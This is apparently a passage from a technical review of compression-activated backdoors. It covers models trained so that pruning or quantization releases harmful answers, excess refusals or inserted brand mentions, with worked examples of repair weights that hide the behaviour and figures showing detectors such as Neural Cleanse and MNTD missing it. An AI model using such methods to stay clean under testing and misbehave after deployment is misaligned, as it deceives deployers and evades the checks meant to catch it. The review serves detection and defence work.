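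Other researchers have also found that pruning weakens refusals, although the size of the effect depends partly on how they measure it. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) gave 100 harmful prompts to Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models pruned to 50%. Pruning Llama-2 with Wanda raised the attack success rate on plain requests only from 16% to 17%. When they added text designed to break refusals, the rate rose from 9% to 24% with ordinary calibration data. Magnitude pruning raised the rate on plain requests to 60%.

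They counted any reply without a typical refusal phrase as a success, so even garbled text would count. Egashira and colleagues graded how harmful the answers were and got the opposite result: 50% magnitude pruning lowered the rate of harmful answers from 7.7% to 5.7% for the original Qwen2.5 and from 7.3% to 4.7% for Llama-3.1, probably because the damaged models could no longer write a useful answer to anything. The two teams tested different models, so the scoring may not explain the whole difference.

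Chhabra and Khalili also looked for a cause inside the models. Earlier work had found a single direction in a chat model's internal activations that controls whether it refuses. The pruned models still had such a direction, but in four of the five, the best layer or token position for reading it had changed. They link this shift to the loss of safety. Their Llama-3 figures do not fit this explanation well, because the version in which the position stayed the same became more vulnerable to the added text (from 1% to 13%) than the version in which it moved (from 1% to 4%).

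Removing whole blocks of a network has a larger effect. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the blocks from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. The models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and 29% to 51% afterwards. The pruning also left them almost unable to do mathematics, and the study did not check whether their answers to unsafe prompts were harmful, so some of the answers that replaced refusals may have been nonsense.

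Light pruning may even make chat models refuse more malicious requests. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) combined 225 malicious tasks with ten jailbreak prompts, which are written to stop a model from refusing. They pruned only the attention layers, using Wanda. Llama-2 Chat refused more often at 10% and 20% sparsity, with an average increase of 8.5%, but at 30% it refused less often than the unpruned model. Vicuna, another chat model, improved moderately, and Mistral hardly changed. Hasan and colleagues argue that the pruned Llama attends less to the jailbreak text and more to the malicious task inside it. Their measure of this shift also peaks at 20% sparsity.

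This does not really contradict the other results. The pruning was lighter and left most of the network untouched, and the benefit was smaller when every layer was pruned. The benefit also depended on the requests. With a standard set of harmful requests in the same ten jailbreak prompts, the unpruned Llama-2 already refused 5,699 of 5,720, and the version at 20% sparsity refused 5,706, a difference too small to mean much.

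Which weights a user prunes can matter more than how many. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) describes a pruning method that targets unsafe behaviour. The method raised a model's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 55.7% to 93.2% without further training. Egashira and colleagues' attack on refusals does the reverse by arranging for standard pruning to remove the weights that make the model refuse.

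## How much pruning it takes to activate a backdoor

Egashira and colleagues never pruned a model by less than 20%, and Guo and colleagues tested SUS only at 2:4 sparsity, so neither study shows how little pruning is enough to activate a backdoor. Evans and Tanner (ICML 2026) tested lower sparsities, starting at 5% for one language model and 10% for image classifiers. They also derived a lower bound on the size of weight change that can alter a prediction.

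They trained each full model together with pruned copies of itself, much as Tian and colleagues had done to cover a range of pruning rates. For image classifiers, the copies had sparsities of 10%, 20% and 50%. They pruned by magnitude, deleting individual weights instead of whole filters.

Each attacked model has a control trained with an ordinary backdoor, which works with or without pruning. The image controls responded to the trigger between 94.7% and 99.4% of the time at every sparsity. Pruning up to 50% therefore does not stop these networks from recognising the trigger, so a low success rate in an attacked model means something in it is suppressing the backdoor. Because the controls are also backdoored, comparing them with the attacked models does not measure how much the attack reduces accuracy relative to a clean model.

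### Image classifiers

The table gives attack success rates in percent for four network designs. The oldest, AlexNet, dates from 2012. The trigger was again a white square.

| Dataset and network | Unpruned | 10% sparsity | 20% sparsity | 50% sparsity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 16.8 | 78.0 | 89.0 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 12.2 | 91.6 | 93.1 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 12.1 | 41.3 | 96.1 | 97.2 |
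| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 13.3 | 14.0 | 15.6 | 95.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, AlexNet | 0.7 | 85.4 | 94.2 | 94.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.6 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 98.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet18 | 0.7 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 27.0 | 27.5 | 32.6 | 89.0 |

Evans and Tanner count an attack as successful above 70%. Five of the eight networks passed that threshold at 10% sparsity, six at 20% and all eight at 50%.

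A classifier that ignored the trigger completely would still score about 10% on CIFAR-10 if the test included pictures from the attacker's chosen class, because that class makes up a tenth of the dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the same baseline would be 0.5%. Most of the unpruned classifiers score close to these baselines, so the unpruned CIFAR-10 figures are better for the attacker than they look. The clear exception is MobileNetV2 on Tiny-ImageNet, which gave the attacker's label to 27% of triggered pictures before any pruning, often enough that a tester who tried a white square on it would notice.

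The average of 41.3% for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 is misleading because its standard deviation is 49.3 points, which is possible only if the backdoor activated almost fully in some training runs and hardly at all in others. Two runs at about 13% and one at about 98% would give this mean and standard deviation, although Evans and Tanner say they repeated every experiment five times. At 20% sparsity the standard deviation was only 1.9 points, so the backdoor was active in every run.

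These numbers depend partly on the attacker, who chooses the sparsities to train for. The classifiers were trained to misbehave at 10%, and most of them did. They might also activate at 5% if trained for it, but nobody tried. The experiments tested only the sparsities used in training, so the point at which MobileNetV2's backdoor becomes active could be anywhere between 20% and 50%.

Pruning reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10. The attacked ResNet18 fell from 93.7% unpruned to 93.1% at 50% sparsity, and AlexNet had the largest loss, at 2.3 points. MobileNetV2 on Tiny-ImageNet again did worst, falling from 42.0% to 36.0%, while its control lost only 0.2 points.

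Evans and Tanner suggest that the backdoor in MobileNetV2 activates late because the network's blocks expand the data into many channels before compressing it again, and the expansion step contains many small weights. Magnitude pruning would delete these first and leave the main pathways intact until the sparsity is high. They did not test this explanation, and it accounts for the survival of ordinary accuracy better than for the backdoor staying hidden, because an attacker needs many small weights for the repair. Also, if pruning removes the same share of weights from every layer, as their definition of magnitude pruning implies, small weights in one layer cannot protect another.

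On CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 and ResNet18 may have activated late partly because their training loss put more emphasis on suppressing the backdoor than the loss for AlexNet and VGG16 did. On Tiny-ImageNet, the emphasis was the same for all four networks, and MobileNetV2 was still the last to activate. So the architecture probably does matter, even if the proposed reason is wrong.

### RoBERTa and Phi-2

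RoBERTa is a language model that Facebook released in 2019 for analysing text. Evans and Tanner trained it on SQuAD, a collection of questions that a model answers with a phrase from a given passage. The trigger was a special token in the question, and the attack succeeded if the answer contained the attacker's chosen token. The success rate was 1.0% before pruning and 99.7% at 5% sparsity. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 76.3%, about two points below the control's.

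This is the lowest activation threshold in the published work, but it needs confirmation. The same paper has a table for low-rank approximation, which compresses a model by replacing a weight matrix with a simpler one. All six averages for the attacked RoBERTa in that table are identical to those in the pruning table. Two separate experiments are unlikely to agree that closely, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other.

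Evans and Tanner offer an explanation for why RoBERTa needs less pruning than the image classifiers. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns of different strengths. An image network relies mostly on a few strong patterns, while a transformer spreads information over many, so they argue that deleting even a few weights can change a transformer's behaviour considerably. But accuracy barely changed at 5% sparsity, which fits poorly with this explanation. BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, also tolerated much heavier pruning in Gordon and colleagues' tests. A simpler explanation is that the RoBERTa attack was trained for 5% and 10% sparsity, whereas the image attacks started at 10%.

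Egashira and colleagues had shown pruning-activated behaviour in language models three months before the paper, using larger models and no trigger. The paper nevertheless describes earlier pruning-activated backdoors as limited to image classifiers.

The attack on Phi-2, a small text-writing model from Microsoft, worked much less well. On the same question-answering task, the results in percent were:

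| Sparsity | ASR, attacked | Accuracy, attacked | Accuracy, control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpruned | 32.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 |
| 20% | 99.5 | 64.5 | 88.5 |
| 30% | 99.5 | 49.0 | 87.0 |
| 40% | 99.5 | 47.0 | 86.5 |

A tester who knew the trigger would see it work on a third of the questions before pruning. A deployer who checked the model at 20% sparsity would find that it now got a quarter of the questions it used to answer correctly wrong. The control lost only 2.5 points at that sparsity, so the drop comes from the attack rather than from pruning alone. Attacks on language models don't always cause such a drop. Egashira and colleagues' refusing version of Qwen2.5 did about as well on benchmarks after pruning as the pruned original. The Phi-2 figures have no standard deviations and are all multiples of 0.5, so they may come from a single run on as few as 200 questions.

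### The smallest change that can flip a prediction

A user might hope to prune so lightly that no backdoor could activate. Evans and Tanner derive a condition for this from three quantities.

The margin γ is the correct class's score minus its closest rival's. The size of the weight change, ‖Δθ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights. Pruning sets the deleted weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so only the deleted weights contribute to this sum. In the earlier four-weight unit, deleting −0.5 and −0.4 gives √(0.25 + 0.16), or about 0.64. The sensitivity L is the most that the scores for a given input can change per unit of weight change.

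By the definition of L, a weight change of size ‖Δθ‖ changes the scores by at most L·‖Δθ‖. The change in scores is also measured as the square root of a sum of squares, taken over all the classes.

For the prediction to flip, another class has to catch up with the correct one. The most efficient way is to lower the correct score and raise the rival's by the same amount. If the scores are 5 and 3, lowering the first by 1 and raising the second by 1 closes the gap of 2, and the size of this movement is √(1² + 1²) = √2. In general, a movement of size m can close a gap of at most √2·m. Combining the two limits, a prediction can flip only if

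γ ≤ √2·L·‖Δθ‖

If the right-hand side is smaller than the margin, no weight change of that size can alter the prediction, however the attacker trained the model.

The four-weight unit has a single output, so the factor √2 drops out, and its sensitivity is the length of the input vector. For the triggered input (0, 1, 1, 1), that is √3, or about 1.73. Deleting the repair weights can therefore shift the output by at most 1.73 × 0.64, or about 1.11. It takes a shift of 0.3 to make the unit fire, so the bound allows a flip, and the actual shift is 0.9. For the clean input (1, 0, 0, 0), the bound allows a shift of 0.64, but pruning does not change the output because the deleted weights multiply zeros. The bound does not reflect this because it depends only on how far the weights move, not on the direction.

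The attacker's training controls the direction. The smallest change that would make the unit fire on the triggered input has a size of only about 0.17 and raises each of the last three weights by 0.1. Pruning cannot make that change because it can only set weights to zero.

### One image, pruned in steps

Evans and Tanner applied the bound to the single CIFAR-10 image whose margin they tracked while pruning a ResNet18. The margin started at 2.55, and they estimated L at about 564. Dividing 2.55 by (√2 × 564) gives about 0.0032, the smallest weight change that could flip this prediction.

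| Sparsity | Size of weight change | Bound | Margin after pruning | Flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.0020 | 1.61 | 2.55 | Ruled out |
| 12% | 0.0135 | 10.76 | 2.55 | Possible, but none |
| 16% | 0.0726 | 57.77 | 1.23 | Possible, but none |
| 17% | 0.0914 | 72.87 | −2.83 | Yes |

At 10% sparsity, the bound is below the original margin, so the prediction cannot change. At 12%, the prediction could change, but it doesn't until 17%.

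The limit looks fairly close to the real threshold when measured in sparsity, but it is much less tight when measured in weight change, because the change at 17% sparsity is nearly 30 times the minimum of 0.0032. The two measures differ because magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights first, so each further step removes larger ones. Going from 10% to 17% sparsity deletes 1.7 times as many weights but makes the total change about 45 times as large.

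### Why this is not a certificate for the model

Evans and Tanner conclude that pruning this network by 10% is "certifiably safe" against activating the backdoor. Their calculation supports this for at most one image and one trained copy of the network. That limit matters because, in their own results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the backdoor evidently activated almost fully in at least one training run at the same 10% sparsity. Margin and sensitivity also differ for every image, so showing that a whole model is safe would require checking every input an attacker might use.

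A user cannot calculate the threshold for triggered pictures because they do not know the trigger, and clean pictures may be a poor substitute. In a separate example, Evans and Tanner report a margin of 19.24 for a clean picture and 8.21 for a triggered one, using a ResNet18 with a backdoor that low-rank approximation activates. If that difference is typical and the sensitivities are similar, a threshold calculated from clean pictures would be more than twice as high as it should be.

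The value of L is also only an estimate. The procedure repeatedly nudges the weights and measures how the scores respond, to find the direction in which they respond most. This gives the sensitivity at the unpruned weights, but a strict guarantee needs a value that holds all the way from the unpruned weights to the pruned ones. The sensitivity can rise along the way as units switch on or off. The search also approaches the true maximum from below, so stopping it too soon makes L too small and the supposedly safe range too large. This second error is probably minor here, since repeated estimates differed by less than 0.2%.

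Multiplying together the worst-case sensitivities of all the layers would give a valid bound without the estimate. But that bound can grow exponentially with the number of layers, so it would certify almost no pruning in a deep network. Evans and Tanner describe a related local calculation for Phi-2 as a tool for sensitivity analysis, not a formal certificate, and the same is true of the ResNet18 threshold.

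Even a rigorous threshold near 10% would be of little use to most people who prune language models, since they usually aim for about 50%.

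## What detection tests and user precautions achieve

Someone who wants to delete half of a model's weights cannot rely on staying below a safe pruning threshold. They need either a test that detects the backdoor, before or after pruning, or a pruning method that does not activate it.

### What the detectors look for

Between them, Tian and colleagues and Guo and colleagues ran four well-known tools on their unpruned image classifiers.

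For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier put any picture in that class. Getting a frog classified as a ship normally takes a large change to the picture. If a small white square is enough, the patch for "ship" will be much smaller than the patches for other classes, which reveals the backdoor.

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) raises the activation of individual neurons and checks whether this pushes pictures of different things into the same class.

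In MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), the tester trains many clean and backdoored classifiers, then trains another network to tell them apart. Tian and colleagues used 4,096 classifiers for each combination of network and dataset, half of them backdoored.

CLP (Channel Lipschitzness-based Pruning) is a repair tool that needs no images. It estimates from the weights how strongly each channel (the output of one filter) can amplify a change in its input, and deletes the channels with abnormally high estimates.

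Neural Cleanse can find almost no trace of a backdoor that is cancelled before pruning. In the four-weight unit, the triggered input produces −0.3 before pruning, so the unit stays inactive and the white square is not a shortcut to any class. ABS sets a neuron's output directly, which bypasses the repair weights that feed into that neuron. But SUS has repair weights in every pruned layer, and those in later layers can still suppress the effect. CLP examines the weights themselves, including the injected ones, but it may miss the backdoor because the injected weights need not make any channel unusually sensitive.

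### Results for jointly trained classifiers

Tian and colleagues compared five attacked classifiers with ten clean ones for each combination. They report AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random attacked classifier as more suspicious than a random clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect detection, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table covers attacks trained for a known pruning rate, including the stealthier "distilled" version.

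| Dataset and network | MNTD, ordinary backdoor | MNTD, standard attack | MNTD, distilled attack | Neural Cleanse, ordinary backdoor | Neural Cleanse, standard attack | Neural Cleanse, distilled attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
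| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| GTSRB, MobileNet | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

Both detectors do much worse on the distilled attack than on ordinary backdoors, but they still catch some distilled models. If a model hub accepts false alarms on 10% of clean models, MNTD would catch 73% of ordinary backdoors on CIFAR-10, 66% of the standard pruning attacks and 38% of the distilled ones. Neural Cleanse would catch 35% of the standard attacks and 28% of the distilled ones across both datasets. A single distilled model would therefore probably get through, but an attacker who uploads ten should expect several to be caught.

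When Neural Cleanse flagged an attacked classifier, it usually identified the wrong class as the target. For the standard attack on ResNet-18 with GTSRB, its AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.20 when it must also identify the attacker's target class. It was probably detecting some other effect of the unusual training. The error would not matter to a hub that rejects every suspicious model, but a hub that investigates further would find nothing wrong with the flagged class.

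MNTD's results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 should be read with caution, because the detector failed to train properly there and barely recognised ordinary backdoors. Tian and colleagues conclude that MNTD detects neither the ordinary backdoor nor their own attacks in this case. That conclusion does not fit the score of 0.88 for their standard attack, the highest MNTD score for any of their pruning attacks trained for a known rate.

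### Attacked classifiers that look cleaner than clean ones

MNTD's scores for the standard attack on GTSRB are the strangest results in the table. An AUC of 0.01 means that the detector almost always rated the attacked classifier as less suspicious than a clean one. Anyone who knew this could reverse its ratings and have a nearly perfect detector.

Tian and colleagues suspected that MNTD was responding to the training for compression rather than to the backdoor. To check, they removed the trigger from the training loss, which produced harmless classifiers that were still trained alongside a pruned copy. On GTSRB, MNTD's AUCs for telling these from ordinary clean classifiers were 0.06 for VGG-16, 0.04 for ResNet-18 and 0.30 for MobileNet. These are almost the same as for the attacked classifiers, so the explanation looks right for GTSRB. On CIFAR-10, MNTD hardly distinguished the harmless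 classifiers from clean ones for ResNet-18 (0.43) and MobileNet (0.39), but its AUC for VGG-16 was 0.79. Much of the 0.88 for the attacked VGG-16 may therefore also come from the training for compression.

A tester could flag scores that are unusually low as well as unusually high. This would catch the standard attack on GTSRB, but it would also flag models that honest developers have trained to withstand pruning. It would do little against the distilled attack, whose scores lie closer to those of clean classifiers.

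### Results for SUS

Neural Cleanse flagged no class in any of the nine SUS networks Guo and colleagues tested with it, under either version of the attack. Some margins were narrow. For SUS-R on the digit network, for example, the smallest patch had a size of 35, and a size below 32 would have been flagged. Guo and colleagues left out ViT-B/16 because searching for a patch for each of its 200 classes would have taken several days of GPU time.

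ABS ranks the classes by suspicion, and the attacker's target was not among the top three in any of the 18 rankings. Random guessing among ten classes would have put it there about five times. One possible reason is that the attacker trains the unpruned classifier to resist being pushed towards that class. The rankings do not show whether ABS would have passed these classifiers as clean. Guo and colleagues also report no results for ordinary backdoors in the same networks, so it is hard to tell how well either detector was working.

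CLP did not remove the backdoor. After CLP deleted the suspicious channels and the user applied 2:4 pruning, the attack still succeeded on at least 96.9% of triggered pictures in every network. On VGG-19 and the two DenseNets, CLP barely changed accuracy or the attack success rate, so it probably found little to delete. On some of the other networks, CLP lowered accuracy by up to four percentage points.

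### Testing the classifier after pruning

Once pruning has removed the repair weights, the classifier has an ordinary backdoor, which existing detectors are designed to find. Tian and colleagues pruned their distilled CIFAR-10 classifiers and ran both detectors again. The table gives the AUCs.

| Network | MNTD, known rate | Neural Cleanse, known rate | MNTD, range of rates | Neural Cleanse, range of rates |
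| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| MobileNet | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The paper's conclusion that testing the compressed model reliably detects the backdoor holds for ResNet-18 and largely for MobileNet, but not for a VGG-16 trained for a range of pruning rates. The backdoor in that VGG-16 was active, with the attack succeeding on more than 89% of triggered pictures, yet Neural Cleanse rated the model less suspicious than most clean classifiers. MNTD's lower score is less surprising because it was already poor at recognising ordinary backdoors in this network. Neural Cleanse had scored 0.90 on those, and the paper does not explain why it failed here.

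Testing the pruned model is the best-supported precaution for image classifiers. It needs no new tools, and the tester does not need to know how the attacker hid the backdoor. Guo and colleagues also recommend checking for backdoors after pruning and after any fine-tuning, but they report detector results only for unpruned classifiers.

### Testing a pruned language model

Neural Cleanse can try every class in turn because a classifier has a fixed list of them. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) says that defences built for classifiers do not transfer easily to models that generate text, partly because those models have no fixed list of possible outputs.

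The main language-model attack needs no trigger, so ordinary prompts can expose it, but only if the tester asks the right kind of question and recognises a bad answer. Harmful requests will expose a model that complies with them, but not one that refuses requests for recipes or promotes a restaurant. Multiple-choice benchmarks can also miss these refusals.

A more general test would give the same varied prompts to the model before and after pruning and compare the full answers for systematic differences, such as more refusals or a recurring word. The deployer always has the unpruned model to compare with. Pruning also makes some models without backdoors give more harmful answers, so the tester needs to know how much change is normal.

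Testers need more prompts to detect rare behaviour, such as that of the pruned Llama that mentioned McDonald's in 4.7% of its answers. At that rate, a tester who read 20 answers would have a 38% chance of seeing no mention. With 100 answers, the chance would be below 1%.

A hub might not need to try every pruning setting. Each of the 15 models that Egashira and colleagues attacked misbehaved on at least 80.7% of test prompts when pruned with Wanda at 50% sparsity, so a tester who looked for the right behaviour would have caught all of them with this one setting. An attacker who knew that hubs used a fixed setting could try to design a backdoor that stays inactive under it.

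Comparing answers can miss a backdoor that also needs a trigger phrase. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) trained language models to misbehave after any of 13 changes that users commonly make, including pruning, quantization and merging with another model. In one version, the changed model answers in Chinese when the prompt contains a certain three-word phrase. After 20% magnitude pruning, their Llama-3.1-8B did this for 96% of prompts with the phrase and 1% of prompts without it. A tester who did not know the phrase would be very unlikely to discover the backdoor by asking ordinary questions.

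Comparing the unpruned model with the original it was trained from can sometimes hint at an attack. The Llama model that Zhan and colleagues trained to comply with harmful requests after such changes kept only about 91% of the original's benchmark performance. They consider this drop too small to make an attack easy to identify, and innocent fine-tuning can reduce performance as much.

### Choosing the calibration data

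Users who cannot test for every behaviour might try to prune in a way that does not activate the attack. Egashira and colleagues tested several such precautions, mostly on the models built to give harmful answers, and found no perfect defence.

Users can calibrate on safety data. The simulated user computed the pruning scores by running harmful requests paired with refusals, instead of WikiText, through the model. The table gives success rates and average benchmark scores, in percent, at 50% sparsity.

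| Model and method | ASR, WikiText | ASR, safety data | Benchmarks, WikiText | Benchmarks, safety data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SparseGPT | 86.7 | 3.7 | 56.0 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Wanda | 93.0 | 90.3 | 55.2 | 54.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SparseGPT | 36.0 | 0.1 | 43.7 | 39.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda | 92.3 | 93.3 | 38.6 | 37.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B, SparseGPT | 89.3 | 1.0 | 47.8 | 44.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B, Wanda | 80.7 | 86.7 | 46.6 | 45.0 |

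Calibrating on safety data almost eliminates the attack under SparseGPT, but lowers benchmark scores by three to four points. It gives no useful protection under Wanda. The likely reason is that the repair weights rank low whatever the calibration text, so both methods still delete them, but SparseGPT also corrects the remaining weights to preserve the unpruned model's outputs on that text. If those outputs are refusals, the corrections preserve the refusals.

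The SparseGPT results are probably close to a best case. The safety data came from the same collection that the attacker had used to build and hide the behaviour, and a real user would not have that advantage. The user would also have to guess that harmful answers are the problem, since refusals would be poor calibration data against a model that refuses too much.

General-purpose data sometimes helps by accident, as Open Platypus did against refusals under SparseGPT. Egashira and colleagues tested both this set of reasoning problems and GSM8K against all three attacks on Qwen2.5-7B. The success rates at 50% sparsity were:

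| Behaviour and method | WikiText | GSM8K | Open Platypus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answers, SparseGPT | 86.7 | 90.0 | 55.0 |
| Refusals, SparseGPT | 67.8 | 62.5 | 28.3 |
| Inserted word, SparseGPT | 62.1 | 62.3 | 30.7 |
| Harmful answers, Wanda | 93.0 | 90.7 | 91.0 |
| Refusals, Wanda | 98.4 | 97.7 | 97.3 |
| Inserted word, Wanda | 99.5 | 99.1 | 98.9 |

Open Platypus roughly halves the success of two of the attacks under SparseGPT, but GSM8K makes little difference. Both datasets contain reasoning problems, so reasoning content cannot fully explain the reduction, and a user could not know in advance which dataset would help. With 2:4 sparsity, Open Platypus raises the rate of harmful answers from 50.7% to 54.3%.

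Calibration data affected Wanda more in the attack by Zhan and colleagues. At 20% sparsity, their inserted-word attack on Llama succeeded between 27% and 65% of the time, depending on which of four general text collections the user chose. Small differences in the mask may have mattered more than usual because this sparsity was close to the point where the attack activates. With the default data, the success rate rose from 2% at 10% sparsity to 47% at 20% and 98% at 30%.

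### Putting the deleted weights back

If the repair weights keep the model safe, a user could restore them after pruning. Egashira and colleagues tested this by pruning to 50% sparsity and then restoring a tenth of the deleted weights, which lowered sparsity to 45%. In the "exact" version, the user knows which weights the attacker used for the repair. In the "guessed" version, the user restores the lowest-scoring 5% of the weights in the published model. The table gives the percentage of answers that were harmful.

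| Model and method | Nothing restored | Exact repair weights | Guessed repair weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SparseGPT | 86.7 | 3.7 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Wanda | 93.0 | 14.0 | 75.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SparseGPT | 36.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda | 92.3 | 1.3 | 35.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B, SparseGPT | 89.3 | 2.7 | 54.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B, Wanda | 80.7 | 5.0 | 71.0 |

Restoring the exact weights works well, which is direct evidence that these few weights were suppressing the behaviour. Guessing which weights to restore helps in every case but leaves most of the pruned models dangerous. It probably misses many of the repair weights because the attacker's training lifts them out of the lowest 5%, though not far enough to survive pruning. Restoring a larger share might catch more of them, but the user would then have to delete other, more important weights to reach the same sparsity.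 Egashira and colleagues did not try this.

To find the exact weights, the user needs the pruning scores of the model as it was before the attack. The user can get these if the attacker altered a well-known open model, because anyone can download the original. But a user who has the original can usually prune that instead. Finding the exact weights would mainly help someone who wants an ability that the attacker claims to have added.

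A user with both copies could also check which weights changed. The attack changes weights near the top and bottom of the ranking and freezes those in between, an unusual pattern for ordinary fine-tuning. Nobody appears to have tested this as a detector, and an attacker could probably disguise the pattern.

### Fine-tuning the pruned model

Fine-tuning can remove the behaviour quickly if the training data targets it. Egashira and colleagues fine-tuned the harmful-answer version of Qwen2.5-7B after 2:4 pruning, keeping the deleted weights at zero. Training on general instructions improved its benchmark scores but did not reduce the harmful answers. When refusals of harmful requests made up half the data, the rate of harmful answers fell almost to zero within five training steps, and benchmark scores improved about as much as with general instructions alone.

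This takes little effort, but the user again has to know which behaviour to correct. The refusals would be unlikely to stop a model from mentioning McDonald's, for example. The test also covered only one model and one behaviour, and its refusals came from the same collection that the attacker had used.

Guo and colleagues got a similar result when they fine-tuned their pruned SUS classifiers on clean pictures, using a tenth as many as in the training set. The backdoor still worked on at least 99.7% of triggered pictures in all ten networks.

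In a preliminary experiment, Zhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data could activate their attack instead of removing it. They suggest that their models had become sensitive to weight changes in general. Someone who fine-tunes such a model should therefore test it again afterwards, even if they never prune it.

### Quantizing the pruned model

Users often quantize a model after pruning it, to save more memory. This changes all the surviving weights slightly, so it might conceivably disturb the injected behaviour. Egashira and colleagues tried two kinds of quantization on Qwen2.5-7B after 2:4 pruning: FP8, which stores each weight in 8 bits, and GPTQ, which they used at 4 bits. The success rates in percent were:

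| Behaviour and pruning method | Pruned only | Pruned, then FP8 | Pruned, then GPTQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answers, Wanda | 76.7 | 75.7 | 69.3 |
| Refusals, Wanda | 96.3 | 96.3 | 95.7 |
| Inserted word, Wanda | 81.9 | 81.3 | 77.0 |
| Harmful answers, SparseGPT | 50.7 | 57.3 | 64.7 |
| Refusals, SparseGPT | 40.9 | 36.1 | 43.1 |
| Inserted word, SparseGPT | 34.7 | 36.3 | 29.6 |

The attack survives in every case. The largest change is an increase in harmful answers, from 50.7% to 64.7%, when GPTQ follows SparseGPT. Quantization cannot restore the repair weights, and its rounding is evidently too small to disrupt the behavior trained into the injected weights.

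### Defences published in 2026

No defence published in 2026 appears to have been tested against a pruning-activated attack. Guo and colleagues leave defences against SUS to future work. Zhan and colleagues recommend testing models in the form in which they will be deployed, as Tian and colleagues recommended in 2021.

Recent defences for language models mostly target ordinary backdoors, and some treat pruning as a remedy. For example, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) compares its method with a baseline that deletes the smallest half of the weights in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a model. If the model has a pruning-activated backdoor, such pruning could delete the repair weights and activate the backdoor.

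The most closely related defence targets a quantization attack. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes a check for adapters downloaded from strangers. The user tests the adapter on both the full-precision model and the quantized version they plan to deploy, using the same task with known correct answers, and rejects it if quantization introduces too many new errors. Users could easily run the same check on a model before and after pruning. It should catch a model that starts refusing the user's own questions, but it could miss one that answers them correctly and adds a brand name.

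## Pruning-triggered and quantization-triggered attacks compared

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision, typically in 8 or 4 bits instead of 32, by rounding each weight to one of a small set of values. An attacker can exploit this rounding much as others exploit pruning. The full-precision model behaves well, and the user activates the backdoor by quantizing it. Tian and colleagues (2021) built attacks of both kinds, while *Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues, 2021) studied only quantization.

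### How rounding hides a backdoor

The simplest quantization methods need no calibration data. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) attacks three of them: LLM.int8(), which uses 8 bits, and FP4 and NF4, which use 4. All three split the weights into blocks and divide each weight by the largest absolute value in its block, called the scale s. They then round the result to the nearest of a fixed set of values between −1 and 1.

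Many different weights therefore round to the same stored value. If a weight rounds to αⱼ, and αⱼ₋₁ and αⱼ₊₁ are the neighbouring values on the list, the weight can lie anywhere between

s·(αⱼ₋₁ + αⱼ)/2 and s·(αⱼ + αⱼ₊₁)/2

without changing the quantized model. The attacker uses this freedom for the repair.

In this example, a unit has four weights, and quantization restricts each one to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. As before, the attacker wants the unit to fire on the triggered input only after compression.

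| | Weights | Clean input (1, 0, 0, 0) | Triggered input (0, 1, 1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious model, before repair | 1.0, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1.0, fires | 0.5, fires |
| Published model, full precision | 1.0, 0.3, −0.2, −0.2 | 1.0, fires | −0.1, silent |
| Published model, quantized | 1.0, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1.0, fires | 0.5, fires |

The second weight can fall to 0.3 because anything between 0.25 and 0.75 rounds to 0.5. The last two can fall to −0.2 because anything between −0.25 and 0.25 rounds to 0. The first weight can't change because it sets the scale for the block.

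The language-model attack follows the same order. The attacker fine-tunes a model to misbehave, works out the interval for every weight, and then trains the misbehaviour out of the full-precision model. Whenever a training step pushes a weight out of its interval, the attacker moves it back to the edge. A later attack, in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026), also injects the behaviour first and then removes it from the full-precision model while keeping the weights within such limits.

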